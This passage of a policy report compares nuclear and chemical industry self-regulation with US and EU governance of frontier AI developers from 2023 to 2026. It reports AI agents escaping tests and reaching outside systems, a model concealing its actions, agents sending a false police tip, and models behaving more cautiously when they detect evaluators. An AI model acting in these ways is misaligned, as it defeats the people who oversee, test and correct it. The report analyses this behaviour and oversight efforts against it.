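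These are INPO's own figures, and they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every company joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way they can for Responsible Care. NEI, the industry's lobby group, also credits the regulator and the companies' own safety culture in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). A plant that runs without interruption also earns more, which gave its owner another reason to improve.

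Critics worried that the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If so, INPO may have weakened the threat of regulation that gave its advice force. The two bodies remain on good terms, and NRC chair David Wright spoke at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

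Private inspections can also miss serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO blamed a weak safety culture at the plant and had every other American nuclear station review the case.

### Why INPO had more force

INPO's findings came from people who had inspected the plant themselves, and those findings went to rival executives and an insurer who understood them and had reason to act. Chemical companies wrote their own assessments and sent them to an association that wanted to keep them as members. Publicity does not explain the difference between the two programmes, because INPO's ratings were secret while anyone could look up a chemical plant's toxic emissions. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties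 from "informed outsiders".

The possible penalties were also very different. A chemical company that lost its CMA membership would have lost some help with lobbying and public relations, but could have gone on making chemicals. A nuclear company could lose affordable insurance or, if the NRC intervened, its permission to operate.

Both industries feared that one company's accident would hurt all the others, but the nuclear companies had more to lose. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical maker, yet the American government was never likely to close the whole industry. Nuclear companies needed government permission for every reactor, and they might all have lost it after another accident like Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw the same danger in offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*,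 the commission wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers.

The commission recommended that oil companies set up a body like INPO, but Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* identified two obstacles. Oil companies compete, so cooperation among their executives raises more antitrust concerns than cooperation among regulated utilities does, and the companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. In the 1980s most American power companies were regional monopolies with few secrets to keep from one another.

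Frontier AI developers are closer to the oil companies in this respect. If an AI version of INPO sent engineers from one developer to inspect a direct competitor, they might see how it trains its models, so the organization would probably need inspectors who did not work for a rival. The White House accord of September 2026, under which the companies largely police themselves, provides for outside auditors. But if those auditors check only whether a developer has a safety process, they could approve the developer without checking whether its models are safe, much as Responsible Care's auditors certified companies without requiring them to pollute less. The US government's AI testing body cannot shut down a developer the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

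## American voluntary agreements with AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Two American presidents have asked AI developers for voluntary promises. Joe Biden obtained the first set in July 2023 and soon added a binding order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump then favoured a hands-off policy until 2026, when models that could break into computer systems alarmed his officials. The table shows whether each step gave people outside the companies more or less influence.

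| Date | Step | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Starting point | Public pledges without penalties |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Stronger | Legal duty to report safety tests |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Slightly stronger | Companies promise to define intolerable risks |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements | Stronger | Government testers see two companies' models before release |
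| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Weaker | The reporting duty ends |
| June 2026 | Order on early access | Stronger | Security agencies can get up to 30 days with a model |
| August 2026 | Testing framework | Unclear | The government does not publish it |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Mixed | Outside auditors, but no reports to the government |
| October 2026 | Demand for incident reports | Slightly stronger | White House calls notification obligatory |
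| December 2026 | Milestones for the accord | Stronger | First deadlines |

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. These included testing their models before release with help from outsiders, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and publishing what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

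Biden's administration presented the pledges as a first step. It was already preparing an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policies. Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

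Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic check on the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and rated all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

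The method measures disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security details secret. But the pledges set up no confidential channel for government inspectors to check those details, so outsiders could not tell which companies were careful.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges caused the good behaviour. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* made the same point in November 2024 and reported that Google and Salesforce had published updates on their progress. After Trump's election, FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their pledges, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

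### A legal duty that a new president could cancel

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. It was the only step in the table that imposed a legal duty on developers. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger (2026) that the administration had recognised from the start that such pledges would not be enough.

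The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reports in September 2024, but never completed it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers from several countries, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The 2023 pledges had not included this second promise. But each company set its own limits and judged whether it had crossed them.

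In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a launch.

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his administration ended the requirement to share safety test results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that three days after taking office, Trump told officials to end Biden's other measures on advanced models. The testing centre kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

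The 2023 promises had therefore led to a legal duty within about three months, much faster than any of the treaties. But the duty came from an order by Biden, which Trump could end without anyone's agreement. By contrast, a government that wanted looser ozone limits had to persuade other members of the Montreal Protocol or leave it.

### Early access for the security agencies

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026 changed the administration's thinking. Officials drafted an executive order in May but shelved it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final version ruled out such an approach.

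Trump signed the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies measure hacking ability with classified tests. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together.

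The May draft had allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, does not require companies to wait for the testers to finish, and gives the government no veto. But companies that sell to federal agencies, banks and hospitals could gain credibility by taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

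In return, the order commits the government to protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and it sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can find and fix software flaws together. These reciprocal terms are much like those of Britain's AISI.

The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify for the 30-day review.

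Agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, and the administration did not publish it. The tests assess a model's offensive hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, since outsiders need to know who takes part and what happens when a model's results alarm the testers.

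### Does the government decide when a model comes out?

Participation under the June order was voluntary, but the government's behaviour that month suggested otherwise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Anthropic had reportedly worked with officials to find security flaws in its Fable model, and they had raised no objection to the planned release, before the Commerce Department used export controls to force the model offline. The order did not change the department's export-control powers.

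The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

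By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that companies still decide their timing and extent, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The same article reports that Anthropic regained permission to offer its models only after weeks of negotiations.

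The denial accurately describes the June order but not what happened to these two companies. OpenAI received its "request" shortly after the Commerce Department took a competitor's product off the market, so refusing would have been very risky. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the government in practice cleared the most capable models of two leading developers. There is no comparable evidence that it clears every release or that it has followed a regular procedure since August. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was concealing its actions, Sanger described the decision as the company's own.

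Developers were also unsure which part of the government to ask. The White House made the request to OpenAI, while the Commerce Department imposed the ban on Anthropic's models. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but he called its approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

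The Decoder suggests that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon contributed to the ban. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by classifying the company as a supply chain risk. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the ban. But without published criteria, a developer cannot tell whether officials are worried about its model or punishing it for something else.

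### The testing centre loses its independence

An independent testing body could have eased that suspicion by publishing its findings. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told the centre to remove its May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. OpenAI, which the centre tests, was among the companies that argued for preserving the centre's powers.

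The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after his appointment. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company. His successor stayed a few months. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office. Lutnick had invited both men in the spring to help manage the centre.

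A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people outside the government argue in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

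Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a test result. But the president's advisers, who also want American companies to grow quickly, now control what the testers publish. If they suppressed an inconvenient finding, the public would probably learn of it only if someone leaked it.

### The accord of 29 September

By the autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump invited technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the 308-word text, including four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

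| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking in unintended ways | Which tests to run and how much risk to accept |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a launch |
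| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who selects and pays the auditor, and who sees the findings |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if the company does not |

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, names no auditor and does not require anyone to publish an audit or send it to the government. Business Standard notes that it sets no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The four layers do not include a promise to place outside experts with the power to blow the whistle in the development process, although Sanger wrote that the companies had committed to this. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an auditor who visits once a year.

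The accord is weaker than the 2023 pledges on publishing information. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the Los Angeles Times that the earlier commitments had included specific guidance on tests and transparency reports. The accord is stronger on company management, because it makes directors responsible for following up on an auditor's findings.

It also has fewer signatories. Five of the six, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, had signed in 2023 as well, and xAI was new. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

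Although Trump signed the accord, it places duties only on the companies and no reciprocal duties on the government. A Pentagon laboratory training its own model, for example, would not need an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

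### Incident reports and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February 2027.

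Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that it expected full transparency from the company and that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional", and called this "a critical national security obligation". The accord, then only days old, does not require companies to report incidents, and the White House did not explain where the obligation came from. Anthropic disclosed the incident voluntarily, so the case does not show what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

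Citing a White House statement, CNA reported that task force officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. The companies are also to announce a "roadmap and timeline" by that day for the technical controls that monitor their models, according to the fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

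The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because a company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day has broken a promise. But a roadmap is only a plan for controls, so a company could publish one on time with the controls still months away. The milestones add no penalty for lateness. They also leave it unclear whether all six companies will follow the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

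### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have offered more than the accord requires. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI and proposed embedded evaluators to confirm that any slowdown was real. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

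OpenAI made a similar promise and in November named four organisations that would carry out its first assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released, for signs that they could secretly work against their developer. If it finds any, it will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect the behaviour.
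- METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success. One will look at the model's behaviour and the other at how well OpenAI monitors it.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after the main training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training and help OpenAI's researchers find faults in them.

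Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They can also talk to the engineers who built it. Access to engineers could answer one of Maurice Chiodo's criticisms of Amodei's plan. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents was as useless as giving none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

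The developer chooses the evaluators in both schemes. OpenAI selected its four organisations and agreed with each what it would examine. ITPro's account of the agreements does not mention who pays. OpenAI has promised public reports, and Goodfire will publish its findings even though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But the Associated Press points out that companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, works for an agency that the inspected company cannot dismiss.

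Working inside a company may also make evaluators less critical. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such an arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worried that auditors would befriend the staff they were judging. Both also doubted the promise on redactions, since the company would decide what counted as proprietary. A panel independent of the company could settle such disputes, but Amodei's proposal leaves Anthropic the right to redact.

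Even an evaluator with full access can get misleading results. Transluce reported in August that frontier models given the same tasks behaved differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

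### The argument over self-policing

The administration's main argument is about China. Trump says the United States must stay ahead in AI, and his officials say regulation would help China overtake it. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser until early 2026, wrote on social media that the accord was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He has a point about the delay, since Biden's government needed about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence, which said that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced only a plan for experts to talk.

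But Sacks was comparing the accord with an international treaty, and the accord's critics mostly want national law. Congress could require independent audits of American developers without China's agreement. The administration would reply that even national rules slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carry on. The strength of that argument depends on what the rules require. The accord already commits the companies to audits, so making them compulsory would add little delay for a company that intended to keep its promise.

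Another argument for self-policing is that federal rules take years to write and the companies understand their systems better than any agency does. But David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law", partly because developers now produce new generations of models within weeks.

The evidence on the 2023 pledges does not fully support Myers West's claim that self-regulation has consistently failed, since companies kept the pledges in part and some kept them well. The incidents of 2026 support a narrower criticism, because several companies conscientiously tested their models before release, as they had promised in 2023, but their agents escaped during the tests. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, adds that companies can pressure evaluators they employ or hire.

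The companies face some outside pressure. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, and California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four evaluators. Neither action gives the accord's auditors any power of their own. Robinson's point about speed also applies to the accord's timetable. The companies have four months, until the end of January 2027, to adopt minimum standards, and the accord does not stop them from releasing new models in the meantime.

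## The European code of practice: a voluntary text with a law behind it

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then worked out the details with the companies, whereas the United States began with voluntary promises and never backed them with a lasting law. The Act places binding duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties.

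All these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models must also test them for "systemic risks" (harms on a very large scale), reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and intrusion.

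The Act presumes that a model belongs in the advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models in the group. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it.

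The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What a signatory promises

A company that signs the safety and security chapter must first write a framework for managing its risks. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the company releases the model.

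Suppose a developer has defined a tier for models that can break into well-protected networks without human help, and a new model reaches that tier in tests. The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria and, if it is not, add safeguards and assess the model again. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, four kinds of risk always need this treatment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

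Signatories must also let qualified outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to one that has already passed or the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators should get access to the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model, the risks the company found and what it did about them, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. A company also has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took far longer than that to report the Medicare breach in Australia.

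In return, the Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. EU law also requires the AI Office to keep signatories' information confidential, and under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code creates no legal obligations, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out. The Commission can therefore fine a signatory for breaking the Act but not the code.

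### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small firms that don't train models near the frontier, so the total matters less than which companies signed. Meta is not on the list, and neither is DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer.

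Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that it created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

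A company that refuses the code still has to obey the law. Meta has to meet the same duties as OpenAI, and xAI has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the code compare its measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information.

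Kaplan's complaint has some force, because the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. But Meta would have faced uncertainty without the code too. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify in detail how, and a company that ignored the code would have to guess what the AI Office would accept.

### How the drafts changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others, according to Portugal Global. They went through three drafts and missed their May 2025 deadline. In February 2025, Kaplan called the requirements unworkable and said that Meta would not sign the text as it stood. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI developers had special workshops with the drafters while civil society had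 much less access.

Some provisions became weaker. According to the European Commission (2025), the third draft, published in March, contained no performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something specific to measure. The drafters tightened the reporting commitments instead. They also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested that the drafters were narrowing the law. The final code requires companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for risks, but it does not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

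Despite industry's objections, the final code also kept outside evaluation, with the two exceptions, and the duty to send the AI Office a report on each model. The number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter, but the drafters merged some of them, so the lower number does not by itself mean weaker rules.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to lobbying. The experts who led work on the safety chapter cited "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. A code that explains existing duties cannot easily add new ones, and an indicator that suited the models of 2025 might have been useless a year later.

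### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests and require companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Neither Britain's AISI nor the American CAISI has any of these powers.

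The maximum fine depends on the company's size:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 billion is 3% of that, or €3 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The €15 million limit applies below a turnover of €500 million, and the 3% limit applies above it. The Commission sets the actual fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

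The same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office can also learn things that a developer has not told it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel for complaints from companies that build products on another firm's model and believe its developer has broken the rules.

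Staffing is the most obvious weakness. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission announced 38 more people that summer. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, put the office's staff at about 125 by October, so the two totals probably count different groups. The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. They cited Britain's AISI as a model because it pays technical staff well, recruits quickly and has hired people from the leading developers.

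### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after gaining its powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most seem to have been about copyright and training data. In a separate set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use of their models after release.

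The incidents of the summer led to a more serious inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to Foo (2026), and both later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek.

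Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

Political pressure may affect what happens next. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and an investigation of two leading American developers would add to the dispute. A legal right of access also does not guarantee access. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

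### Models that are still in testing

The inquiry may depend on whether the Act covers what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The attack on Hugging Face is an especially difficult case because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind it.

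A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules to ordinary testing, but considers that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, arguing that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing.

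The Act gives the Commission's interpretation some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with risks from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell advanced models in Europe, failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That argument would be much weaker against a company that had not put any model on the European market. Even if the argument succeeds, the Commission's interpretation lets it act only after an escape, although safety rules are meant to prevent escapes.

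The code is clearer on this point than the law. Signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that text, so it would be awkward for them to argue that their test environments were outside the AI Office's remit. They could still argue that the code cannot extend the law.

### The military exemption

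The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments were unwilling to give the Commission a role in it. If a company sells the same system to civilian customers, the Act covers the civilian use.

The EU therefore has little reciprocity between governments and AI companies. A European army that used an AI agent built only for military hacking would not have to send the AI Office a risk assessment, or report under the Act if the agent escaped. This military exemption resembles the national security exclusion in the American nuclear agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers armed forces as well as industry.

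### A stronger promise or a softer law?

Critics can argue that the code softened the Act. The law requires companies to reduce systemic risks, but the code lets each company define how much risk is acceptable and propose its own safeguards. Companies can also choose their outside evaluators and, in some circumstances, do without them. If an overstretched AI Office checks only that a company has a framework and follows it, those checks could resemble the later audits of Responsible Care, which examined management systems but not emissions.

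The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They were judging their own work, but the code is stronger than earlier promises. It keeps the basic design of the 2024 Seoul commitments and adds a requirement that signatories give a regulator their frameworks, a report on every advanced model and prompt notice of serious incidents. The regulator can then demand more information or test the model itself.

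The European arrangement placed stronger obligations on companies that had made only voluntary promises, mostly because of the Act. Without the Act, the code would be a more detailed version of the Seoul commitments. The code helped by turning four broad duties into tasks that officials could check.

The AI Office has scrutinized OpenAI and Anthropic even though both signed the code, and it has asked them for more documents than they volunteered. Requesting documents is the mildest of its powers, however. The harder test will be whether it ever tells a signatory that the risk limits the company set for itself are too loose.

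## American state laws and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California passed the first such law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed rules stricter than any state's, but none had passed.

### From a veto to yearly audits

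California's legislature first approved a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyber-attack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

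Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group to recommend something better, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies would check the companies' claims.

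California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does more to set obligations for AI developers than to verify that they meet them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in 2025, also met fierce opposition from the tech industry, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. That December, Transformer (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a copy of California's SB 53. The version she signed was much closer to the California law, and its maximum fines were a tenth of those the legislature had approved. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

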